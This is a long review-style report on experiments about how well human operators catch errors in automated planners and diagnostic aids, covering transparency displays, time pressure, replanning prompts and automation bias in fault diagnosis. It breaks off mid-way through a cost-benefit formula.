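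Confidence labels are riskier when the planner cannot detect its own omissions. If it leaves a storm out of its calculations, its confidence estimate will probably ignore the storm too, and the label will encourage people to accept the faulty plan. The labels in the experiment were accurate on average, but a real planner's may not be in situations its designers did not foresee.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside an aid's advice, in this case on collision problems. But graded alarms, which have a middle level between "ok" and "too high", have improved performance in other experiments. The Australian researchers point out that people in those experiments had a second task. Someone with little time to check each recommendation may benefit more from a label that shows which ones to check.

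### When more transparency meant less checking

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), written for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reviewed the early evidence. Only five studies, including the US Army's work on vehicle teams and convoys, had compared levels of transparency, and nobody had established why extra information sometimes made performance worse.

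Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) later found a clearly harmful effect in an experiment with several uncrewed vehicles, where a display meant to show the machine's reasoning seems to have made its mistakes harder to catch. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that more transparency lowered both the correct rejection rate and d′, a measure of how well participants distinguished correct advice from wrong advice, so they had not simply become more willing to accept advice.

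In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured checking directly by letting participants pay to verify a decision aid's advice with a calculator. The researchers also varied how much money was at stake in each decision. When more was at stake, participants used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

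People who saw a more transparent display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Using it less may still have been sensible, since it reduced their fees. However, an explanation of the aid's reasoning is a poor substitute for an independent calculation, because it can repeat the aid's mistake. A workplace that replaced its own checks with a clearer display could lose protection against such mistakes without noticing, especially if the aid was usually right.

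### More reliable advice and a full minute to decide

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of reliability in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. They randomly assigned 193 people to four groups, each of which completed 120 missions. The Recommender gave accurate information and the right plan on either 65% or 90% of missions. The medium-transparency display showed the Recommender's final score for each vehicle. The high-transparency display also showed which conditions the Recommender had counted and how much each had added to or subtracted from the score.

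Participants had up to 60 seconds to choose a plan and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Accepting a sound plan counted as a correct acceptance only if they also judged the information correctly. This test was stricter than those in the other experiments, because participants who accepted a sound plan but overlooked a harmless error in the information got no credit.

High transparency raised the correct acceptance rate from 88% to 94%. Participants with medium transparency had a lower correct acceptance rate when the advice was only 65% reliable, but reliability made no significant difference for those with high transparency, who saw the full arithmetic. They could apparently see that a particular recommendation was sound even when the Recommender had a poor record.

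With high transparency, people rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one. With medium transparency, they rejected 67% from the more reliable one, so the extra detail did not help them catch faulty plans in the condition most like a dependable real system.

The fall from 76% to 65% deserves some caution because reliability had no significant effect on correct rejection across all four groups, nor did its effect depend significantly on transparency (p = 0.12). The more reliable Recommender also gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, and may still have recommended the right plan on some of them, so each person's rate was based on few faulty plans.

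The longer deadline makes lack of time a less likely explanation for missed errors. People who saw high transparency took an average of 13.5 seconds over correct decisions, less than a quarter of the time available. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell from their data whether people who missed an error had failed to check the graphs or had looked at them and not understood what was wrong.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

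People who ask for an explanation may read it more carefully than people who get one automatically. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), which reports two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The Recommender was right on 80% of missions. For a third of the 150 missions, participants could choose between low and high transparency.

The students chose high transparency on 39% of these missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time and little clutter. In all, 33 of the 161 students never chose it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, students tended to choose it when they thought a mission was difficult, but not when more of their bonus was at stake.

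People were no more accurate when they could choose between the displays than when they had either one throughout. Difficulty may be a poor guide to when the arithmetic needs checking. A mission looks difficult when it has several conditions or evenly balanced weights, but the Recommender can also miss the only storm on an easy one. The researchers don't conclude that people chose high transparency too rarely, because those who used it more may also have differed in other ways.

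Higher stakes did not improve correct rejection either, although they did in the experiment by Loft and colleagues, which used a similar bonus scheme. Stakes may matter more when people have a separate tool for checking, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

Both experiments also tested transparency in missions where participants could not choose their display. High transparency again raised correct acceptance but not correct rejection in both experiments, though this time the overall tests for d′ were not significant. In the second experiment, transparency made no difference for participants who did these missions in their first block of 50, but those who did them in their last block had a higher d′ with high transparency than with low. People may need practice before the graphs help them much.

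Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six experiments their group had run with this task. High transparency raised correct acceptance and d′, sped up correct decisions, reduced workload and increased trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with the advice, and it did not reliably change how often they correctly rejected wrong advice. The missing benefit in the 2024 experiment is therefore unlikely to have been a quirk of one group of students.

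The pooled result may be somewhat too favourable to transparency. The paper reports that d′ rose in all four of the earlier experiments it pooled, so they can't include the one by Bhaskara and colleagues, where d′ fell. They probably also exclude the experiment by Loft and colleagues, which found no gain in accuracy. There may be good reasons to leave out experiments that used different versions of the task, but adding these two would probably weaken the case for detailed displays.

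### False reassurance, or errors that are hard to see?

A well-presented plan, with neat graphs and green outlines, can falsely reassure reviewers that the calculation is sound, so they look less hard for mistakes. The extra detail would then make errors easier to find but also give people less reason to look for them. These effects could have cancelled out in the 2024 experiment, while reassurance had the larger effect in the one by Bhaskara and colleagues.

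The drop in calculator use is the most direct evidence for this explanation. People also trusted the Recommender more and decided faster when they saw its arithmetic. But a display that merely made the task easier would have the same effects, and the decision times cover only correct decisions, in most of which people accepted a sound plan.

The other possibility is that people looked and still missed the errors. Finding an omission means checking several symbols on one part of the screen against graphs on another. If this is the main problem, telling people to be careful won't help much. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested such reminders in the vehicle task. When a participant's trust seemed inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. High transparency made people more accurate, but the messages did not. Participants may have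 ignored them.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, also suggests that studying information more closely is not enough to improve decisions. They compared people who received a recommendation with people who received only the information behind it. Those without a recommendation seemed to study the information more closely, but extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Overall, people decided faster and more accurately with recommendations than without them.

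Still, poor visibility can't fully explain why people missed errors. In the 2024 experiment, people using the high-transparency display caught 75% of the errors in advice labelled somewhat confident and 67% of those in advice labelled highly confident. The researchers assigned these labels to missions at random, so there is no reason to think that the errors were harder to see in the highly confident advice. People must have looked less closely or demanded stronger evidence before rejecting it. Higher stakes in the calculator experiment led people to reject more of the wrong advice, so they could have caught some of the errors they missed at lower stakes.

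Before using the Recommender, the students in the 2024 experiment did 20 practice missions without advice and chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. When the Recommender later gave wrong advice, they chose the right vehicle 72–73% of the time, despite having had more practice. This suggests that the advice led them away from answers they could have found alone. The comparison is imperfect because missions with wrong advice always included a condition that affected the result, and some practice missions may have been easier.

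There is also a simpler reason why detail might help with sound plans but not faulty ones. When a mission is sound, the graphs usually show a correct worked answer, which protects reviewers from their own arithmetic mistakes. When it is faulty, the worked answer is wrong, so reviewers still have to do the calculation themselves and then trust their result over the one on the screen. People would therefore reject fewer sound plans, work faster and find the task easier without catching more errors. This explanation fits the main results of the 2024 experiment without assuming that anyone became complacent, but it does not explain why more detail would make people worse at catching errors, as Bhaskara and colleagues found.

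Eye tracking could help distinguish these explanations. If people who miss an omitted storm never compare its symbol on the map with the graph, the problem is what they choose to check. If they look at both and still accept the plan, they are either not noticing the mismatch or misjudging what it means. A cheaper test would put the map's figure for each condition beside the Recommender's figure. That should improve detection a good deal if the errors are hard to see, and much less if people have stopped looking for them.

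### How far the results extend beyond students

The researchers acknowledge that students differ from trained operators in skills and motivation, and that real vehicle management is more complex. An experienced operator might know which conditions the planner tends to miss and check those first.

In an earlier experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) added a second task, and high transparency again helped mainly with accepting sound advice. It did not make up for the decline in performance caused by the extra work, or by a shorter deadline in another experiment on the same task.

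*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also cites studies with experts in more realistic settings, such as nuclear plant control and ship navigation, which have generally found that transparency helps. But these experts were often supervising a running system and intervening when necessary, rather than accepting or rejecting a single proposal. Displays that help operators follow a system's actions may not help them find errors in a proposed plan.

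Reviews of the wider literature combine experiments on different kinds of work. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers the 17 experiments, out of 1,714 search results, that met its criteria. People responded to a machine's proposals in only six of them. They supervised the automation and could intervene in five, and only monitored it in the other six.

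*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023), which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also significantly increased people's dependence on the automation. The gain in accuracy is good evidence that people and machines often perform better together when the machine's reasoning is visible. But as in the vehicle task, much of that gain may come from people rejecting good advice less often.

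## Approving vehicle plans under time pressure

A reviewer may be short of time because each decision has a deadline, as in the Australian vehicle task, where the operator had 25 seconds to accept or reject a plan. Time can also be short without deadlines if the planner keeps sending new plans, because reviewing them competes with the rest of the operator's job. Shorter deadlines made people worse at using a machine's advice. The experiments on streams of new plans contained no planted errors, so they measured how people coped and how well the vehicles performed, but not how many faulty plans operators approved.

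### Twelve seconds instead of 25

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) compared time limits of 25 and 12 seconds in the vehicle task. With 12 seconds, participants used the Recommender's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display made them more accurate, and they rated it higher for trust and usability, but it did not make up for the harm from the shorter limit.

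People choose to take about 12 seconds to decide. In the group's other 2024 experiment, which also had a 25-second limit, correct decisions took 11 or 12 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit would have cut off many of the slower ones. A deadline does harm when it is shorter than the check a person would otherwise make, but extra time beyond that doesn't seem to make people check more thoroughly. When Gegoff and colleagues allowed a full minute, people with the detailed display left most of it unused and still missed many errors.

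In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) reported that participants also detected the Recommender's errors less often under time pressure. This could be because hurried people judge plans less well or because they agree more readily. If a quarter of the plans are faulty, either change could lower the earlier hypothetical reviewer's correct rejection rate from 60% to 50%.

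| | Correct acceptance rate | Correct rejection rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried (d′ = 1.53, c = −0.51) | 90% | 60% | 82.5% |
| Judges less well (d′ = 1.00, c = −0.51) | 84% | 50% | 76% |
| Agrees more readily (d′ = 1.53, c = −0.77) | 94% | 50% | 83% |

The reviewer misses half of the faulty plans whether they judge less well or agree more readily. Judging less well lowers overall accuracy, but agreeing more readily raises it slightly because most of the plans are sound.

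Since accuracy fell in the experiment, the 12-second limit probably made people worse at telling sound plans from faulty ones. They may also have become more willing to approve plans, but that is unlikely to fully explain the drop. In the group's other 2024 experiment, participants with the simpler display would have had to miss more than half of the faulty plans before approving more plans alone lowered their accuracy. If the main problem is poorer judgment, telling hurried reviewers to be more sceptical would mostly make them reject more plans, both sound and faulty.

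Operators need time to compare a display of the automation's calculations with the map, so such a display may not be most useful when time is short. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process highly transparent information.

### Haste in other tasks

Deadlines can harm people's performance even when they work without automation. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Time pressure affected their performance whether or not they had a decision aid. People who used the aid also agreed with many of its wrong recommendations.

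*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports that hurried people relied more on a face recognition system, but did not accept significantly more of its errors. When the system was wrong, people's final accuracy after its help was lower than their initial accuracy by 31% under low time pressure, 45% under medium and 44% under high. The researchers had predicted roughly this pattern, and the experiment could easily have missed a real effect because the system made only two errors at each level of time pressure. Even with the most time, most people failed to overturn the system's errors. Making an initial judgment evidently did not protect them much, which is another reason to doubt that planning first is a reliable remedy.

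Salatino and colleagues asked 36 Belgian military cadets and officers to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds per decision, and an AI system advised them on some of the decisions. The only reliable influence the researchers report on the share of attacks was the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong and 60% where the choice was morally difficult. The researchers had expected participants to follow the advice more when they had less time.

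Time pressure lowered participants' sense of responsibility from 73 to 71 on a scale from −100 to 100, and AI advice lowered it from 75 to 69. The researchers say the effect of time pressure supports the idea that it may lead to overreliance. But people can feel slightly less responsible for a decision without deciding differently, and the paper does not report how often participants followed wrong advice.

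### Calling on a planner when the orders change

Time pressure can also affect whether people ask for a machine's plan at all. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly MIT students, to match missiles with missions. They could do this by hand or use an automated planner, whose solutions always met the mandatory requirements (the right warhead and navigation equipment) but were usually not the best available. Participants had five minutes in each of two scenarios, but in one of them, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan.

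The change of orders doubled the odds of using the planner (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance did not change significantly. The planner may have made up for the lost time, or 90 seconds may have been enough to cope. A sample of 16 people is also too small to rule out a moderate drop in performance.

The best result under time pressure came from a participant who trusted the planner, had it generate a plan and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. Some others refused to use the planner because the researchers had described its solutions as less than optimal. Several said afterwards that they should have used it once the orders changed, but were under too much pressure to think of it. In this task, accepting an imperfect plan and improving one part of it was a sensible use of 90 seconds because the plan could be mediocre but not dangerous. Someone reviewing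 a route or a weapons plan can't usually assume that.

Boussemart and colleagues note that people under time pressure tend to ignore the information that seems least important first, as the hurried pilots reviewing clearances may have done. This is a particular problem when people are checking for errors, because a fault may lie in a detail that usually doesn't matter.

### Thirty seconds to stop a weapon

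Deadlines are especially risky under management by exception when the machine's action is hard to undo. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself once the rules for doing so were met. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box appeared next to the aircraft's timeline that the operator could use to veto the action.

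In this version, the aircraft fired if the operator was still checking after thirty seconds. That limit is longer than the one in the Australian task, but these operators also had to reroute aircraft, answer questions from commanders and watch three other timelines. The operators showed signs of automation bias.

### How the MIT planner offered new schedules

The main experiments on streams of proposals used an MIT simulator called OPS-USERS. One operator supervised three uncrewed aircraft, one of them armed, and an uncrewed boat. The vehicles searched for moving targets and tracked the ones they found, and the armed aircraft destroyed those the operator had identified as hostile. The operator also had to approve every weapon launch and answer messages from a command centre.

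Cummings, How and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, describe how the operator reviewed a new schedule:

1. A "replan" button turned green and flashed, and a sound told the operator that the planner had a better schedule.
2. The operator pressed the button, and a comparison screen replaced the map.
3. The screen showed the current and proposed schedules as shapes partly filled with colour. The fill represented how much area the vehicles would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would do. More colour meant a better schedule.
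4. The operator could drag a left-out task into the plan. The planner then recalculated, and a third shape showed the result. If the vehicles could not fit the task in, it popped back out.
5. The operator accepted the proposed schedule or the altered one, or cancelled and kept the current schedule.

Operators could compare the shapes at a glance, which helps when time is short. But the shapes scored each schedule by the planner's own measures, so operators could not tell from them that the planner had misjudged where the targets were likely to be. The pilots who compared storm routes by predicted turbulence had the same problem. The comparison screen also covered the map, so operators had to remember the situation they were checking the schedule against.

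The operator also approved only the list of tasks, rather than a complete plan. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves by bidding. Each vehicle bid according to how much a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task. The vehicles could later swap tasks without the operator's approval. This kept the operator's job manageable, but errors in assigning tasks could arise after the review.

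### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Each of the 31 participants did three ten-minute sessions, with a prompt about every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. That comes to roughly 20, 13 or 5 new schedules per session. The planner could have offered an improved schedule about every ten seconds, but the researchers held back the extra ones.

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could cause a high workload and ultimately worsen the whole system's performance. How people responded to prompts to view new schedules also mattered. Only nine of the 31 participants consistently looked when prompted, as instructed. The researchers called these nine "consenters", although they agreed only to look at the schedules and changed about 30% of those they saw. Of the other 22, some largely ignored the planner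 and others followed it only some of the time.

The nine operators performed significantly better than the rest. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own increased their workload and used the vehicles less effectively. Ignoring the planner did not free them for other work, because they replanned more often than it prompted them to.

This doesn't show that following prompts improves performance. The nine played more video games than average and had no military experience, while participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards uncrewed vehicles. People who are quick with this kind of interface may perform better and also have time to answer the prompts. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on a reviewer as a safeguard, because more than two-thirds of the participants did not review plans as instructed, even in ten-minute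 sessions with researchers recording every action.

### Where human changes helped

Cummings and colleagues measured what the nine operators had added by comparing them with a "perfectly obedient" operator. This operator, a single person, completed 27 sessions, accepted every proposed schedule within about half a second and never asked for an extra search.

| Measure | The nine operators, compared with accepting everything |
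|---|---|
| Targets found | More at every interval, by over 20% and up to 50% |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, but no reliable difference at 120 seconds |
| Keeping track of targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

The operators helped most where the planner had a known weakness. The time needed to calculate a search path grew exponentially with its length, so each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead. A vehicle could search nearby areas efficiently but neglect a distant area that no vehicle had visited. An operator looking at the whole map could notice that area and send a vehicle there.

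Tracking required fast, precise calculations about where several targets and vehicles were heading and when to revisit each target. The planner did this well, keeping track of targets between 79% and 99% of the time, so operators could improve little. Destroying a target mostly followed fixed rules, and the armed aircraft followed the target until the operator gave permission.

The 50% figure comes from the best-performing third of the participants, so it is weak evidence of what a typical operator would add. It also combines the benefit of reviewing plans with that of requesting searches. The obedient operator neither changed schedules nor requested searches, while the nine could do both, and some or even most of the gain may have come from searches they requested on their own initiative. A person can improve a mission a great deal by giving the planner better goals while being only average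 at spotting errors in its proposals.

The 30% of schedules that the operators changed do not give a correct rejection rate either, because the researchers did not label any schedule as faulty. A change might have corrected a mistake, expressed a preference or made things worse. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, describe an experiment by Forest and colleagues that shows the difficulty. Six people planned missions for several aircraft, with instructions to maximise the value of the targets and minimise mission time. Plans scored best on those two measures when people could not change how the planner weighed its goals. Participants explained afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as risk, so a cautious change would look like a mistake if plans were scored only on value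 and time.

### How fast the prompts should come

At the 30-second interval, the nine operators searched less area and found fewer targets than at 120 seconds. They did about as well at 45 seconds as at 120. The overall tests found no reliable effect of the interval, so this is weak evidence that 30 seconds was too fast for people to keep up. The planner also covered less area when it replanned more often, even with the obedient operator, who had no judgments to make. Cummings and colleagues suggest that longer intervals gave the vehicles more spare time, which they used for searching.

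Slower replanning also has a drawback. Vehicles could not start new tasks until the next replan, so a two-minute interval could delay tracking or destroying a newly found target.

One answer is to let operators set the prompt rate themselves. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) tested this in a follow-up, reported in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* and in Maere and Clare's *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Operators started at one of three rates and could adjust it as they went. Most did, but the starting rate influenced the rates they chose afterwards.

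The starting prompt rate seems to have acted as an anchor, much as a proposed plan can. Operators who started fast and those who started slow ended up at different rates, whereas they should have ended up at similar ones if they had only been looking for a pace that suited them. So even when operators can adjust the prompt rate, the designer's choice of starting rate still largely determines how hurried they will be. An organisation that wants careful review should probably start its operators at a slow rate and let them speed it up.

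### What checking leaves time for

Suppose a reviewer needs 20 seconds to check a plan and receives one every 30 seconds. Checking takes two-thirds of the reviewer's time, leaving ten seconds out of every 30 for other work. Not all of that time is usable, because people can't work well when they are busy all the time. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier research that found the performance of operators supervising several vehicles or aircraft could drop significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The last column below shows how much other work the reviewer can do before reaching 70%.

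| A new plan every | Share of time spent checking | Time left per plan | Other work per plan before 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 67% | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| 45 seconds | 44% | 25 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 17% | 100 seconds | 64 seconds |

The nine operators in the MIT experiment were busy 44% of the time on average, excluding time spent only watching the screen, and this did not differ reliably between prompt intervals. At the fastest rate, one prompt every 30 seconds, that is about 13 seconds per prompt for identifying targets, answering messages, requesting searches and reviewing schedules combined. They therefore can't have spent close to 20 seconds on each new schedule. A few seconds may be enough to see which shape has more colour, but the students in the Australian task, who had nothing else to do, needed 11 or 12 seconds to choose correctly between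 two vehicles.

Averages also don't show what happens when a plan looks wrong. Suppose the reviewer who receives a plan every 30 seconds spends 50 seconds on a suspicious one. The next plan then waits 20 seconds for review, and the one after that waits ten. The reviewer doesn't catch up until 90 seconds after the suspicious plan arrived, so a check that took only 30 seconds longer than usual has used up all the free time in three intervals. Someone who also has messages to answer and weapons to approve has a strong reason not to start such a check, even though it is the kind most likely to uncover a fault. Designers deciding how often a planner may interrupt should therefore allow for the time it takes to investigate a doubtful plan, which may be much longer than the time it takes to accept a good one.

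The simplest way to protect that time is to send fewer plans. Planners of this kind count a schedule that is 1% better as an improvement, though few people would think it worth an interruption. OPS-USERS normally prompted the operator only when a new schedule was expected to be at least 10% better, and a higher threshold would leave more time for each review. The reviewer could also skip some proposals and check the others properly. Checking every second plan in the 30-second stream would take a third of the reviewer's time instead of two-thirds. Skipping proposals is reasonable if the current plan stays safe while the reviewer is busy, as it often would when the new plan is only expected to make the search more efficient, but not if the new plan responds to a storm or threat that has just appeared.

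Another approach is to change the planner's goals so that fewer of its plans need correcting. Clare and colleagues let operators choose during a mission which goals the MIT planner should weigh. When operators could combine several goals, they rated their own performance and confidence highest, knew more about the situation and had more attention to spare. They also changed the planner's settings less often than when they could choose only one goal at a time. The missions went no better, but the spare attention could help operators who also have to find faults in the plans.

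## Whether people check before they accept: fault diagnosis, icing and air traffic control

Reviewers may accept a plan without checking it even when they have time, and their decisions alone don't show whether they checked. In two experiments, researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology made people click to see the evidence, so that they could record every check (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). More than half of the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the data they needed to reject it.

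### A life-support system with hidden readings

Participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, which kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When something broke, such as a valve leaking or sticking or a sensor failing, an alarm came on and a decision aid called AFIRA displayed its diagnosis. In its most automated version, AFIRA also proposed a repair plan and carried it out once the participant confirmed it, which is a form of management by consent.

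The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs were hidden. Clicking on one displayed it for ten seconds, and the software logged the click. The experimenters had worked out the smallest set of readings that would confirm or refute each diagnosis:

- The simplest faults needed two readings.
- Faults of medium complexity needed three or four.
- The most complex faults needed two readings and two control actions, because only the system's response to those actions could distinguish two similar faults.

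They then calculated what percentage of this set each person had opened between the alarm and the repair order. Someone who opened three of four necessary readings scored 75%.

The participants were engineering students who had spent hours learning to diagnose the faults by hand. They also had two side tasks, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking an icon that appeared about twice a minute. The experimenters told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

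### The first wrong diagnosis

In the first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. Over two hours the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed the next one.

Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 2% of such experiments (Fisher's exact test). The advice evidently misled students who could have found the right answer alone. The storm experiment with airline pilots found an effect in the same direction, but it had too few pilots to be conclusive.

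The aid still prevented more mistakes than it caused. Students who used it got almost every ordinary fault right at the first attempt, compared with about 91% for those who worked by hand. Over all 19 faults, students averaged about 0.4 wrong diagnoses with the aid and 1.7 without it. If people kept the same habits, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before it caused more mistakes than it prevented.

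Mistakes were also fairly easy to recover from in this task. After a wrong repair order, the alarm stayed red, so the person knew to try again. Some students may have accepted the diagnosis partly to see whether the repair would work, which isn't an option when a plan can't be undone.

### Opening the data without taking it in

Only seven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped part of the necessary check. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to check it, like the airline pilots in Olson's review who opened the right page and still missed the error.

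Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because the numbers didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who accepted it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students were "looking but not seeing", going through the usual clicks without thinking about the numbers. But a student who noticed the conflict and dismissed it at once would have been just as quick.

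To find out which it was, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated version of the aid. The aid gave each student a wrong fault diagnosis, which 11 accepted. The simulation stopped as soon as the student had accepted or rejected it, and the student then had to report what the readings had shown.

| What they had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Skipped part of the necessary check | 6 |
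| Opened everything, but could not correctly report what it showed | 4 |
| Opened everything, reported the contradiction and accepted anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. The student who knew about the contradiction could give no clear reason for accepting the diagnosis. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

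This supports the idea of looking without seeing, but the evidence comes from four people, who were questioned after they had made their decisions. A student might have read the flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis for some other reason, and then misremembered the flow as fitting the diagnosis. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey explain in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, that they admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand.

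Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to check it, so a supervisor who audited their clicks would have found nothing wrong.

In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, described in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) found that 74% of 23 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, and about 80% of those had checked too little. On the first nine faults, when the aid was right, the students who went on to accept the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. An audit of this group would therefore have identified the people at risk before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. It would have been much less useful in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, because the students who missed the error and those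 who caught it had checked to a similar extent.

The table shows how often people correctly rejected a wrong diagnosis in each of the three experiments. Each person reviewed one wrong diagnosis, except that half of the students in the last experiment had already seen one at the start of the session.

| | Students | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | 26% |
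| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 1 | 42 | 18 | 57% |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 2, first wrong diagnosis | 44 | 9 | 80% |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 2, second wrong diagnosis | 44 | 2 | 95% |

Even among similar students who did much the same task and had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, the rate ranged from 26% to 80%. Differences in training, the version of the aid and the particular fault could all have contributed. With this much variation inside one laboratory, a catch rate from a single experiment is a poor predictor of what will happen in a control room.

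### Practice with an aid that fails

All of these students had heard that the aid could be wrong, but the warning did not stop many of them from accepting its error. Experiencing a failure had more effect. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 2 of the 44 students who had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis accepted the later one, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (p < 0.03).

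It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Half the students saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and the other half saw 20.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final error | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 accepted it | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the difference comes from the students who had seen the aid fail only five faults earlier. After 20 correct diagnoses, the counts are three and two, so the experiment doesn't establish that seeing one failure protects people for long.

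Some evidence from the longer sessions points the other way. Students who had met an early failure still made 97% of the necessary checks as their trust in the aid recovered, compared with 92% for the others. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. That may be right, but the 16 students who had opened everything show that doing so doesn't guarantee noticing an error.

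Practice also seems to protect people mainly against the kind of failure they have practised. Bahner and colleagues had half of their students experience two missed alarms during training, where a fault occurred but the aid gave no alarm. They only told the other half that failures could happen. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures did not notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised. But the practice made no difference to how many students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. By then, both groups had also experienced two missed alarms in the main session, and most students still trusted the diagnosis.

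It is reasonable to judge each function of a machine on its own record, because an aid that sometimes overlooks faults may still diagnose the ones it finds very accurately. But this means that training has to include every important kind of failure, and nobody can rehearse a failure that the designers did not foresee. Planted targets had a similar limitation in the visual search experiments, where they mostly helped people find targets of the same kind.

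At the second missed alarm, the students without practice did almost as well as the others (22% failed to notice it, compared with 18%). They had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training, but a first failure in training does no damage.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects both experts and novices, and both teams and individuals. This is compatible with the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate". The warning didn't eliminate the bias, and two students accepted the next wrong diagnosis even after an earlier failure. But the fall from nine acceptances to two is a useful improvement, and a trainer who read only the review's conclusion might not try for it.

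None of this shows how practice with failures affects whether people accept sound advice. People who have just seen an aid fail may reject more correct diagnoses as well as more wrong ones, and a trainer would want to measure both.

### What a check costs

People check less when checking is harder. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students completed 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93% for those of medium complexity and 91% for the most complex. The drop for complex faults was greatest among students with the most automated aid. They usually opened the readings but skipped the control actions that would have distinguished one fault from another. They also sent the correct repair order faster, in about 21 seconds compared with 28 for students using the other two versions of the aid, although all three versions gave the same diagnosis.

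Over time, the students also kept opening the necessary readings but opened fewer of the other relevant ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as sensible, since the extra readings weren't needed to verify the diagnosis. Opening fewer readings might be less safe in a real plant, because engineers can't be sure they have listed every reading that could reveal a fault.

Theories of supervisory monitoring, which *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises, hold that people look where they expect the information to be most valuable. A simple version of the calculation shows why they may skip a check. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss from accepting wrong advice, and C the cost of a check. If the check always reveals an error, it pays when

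p × L > C

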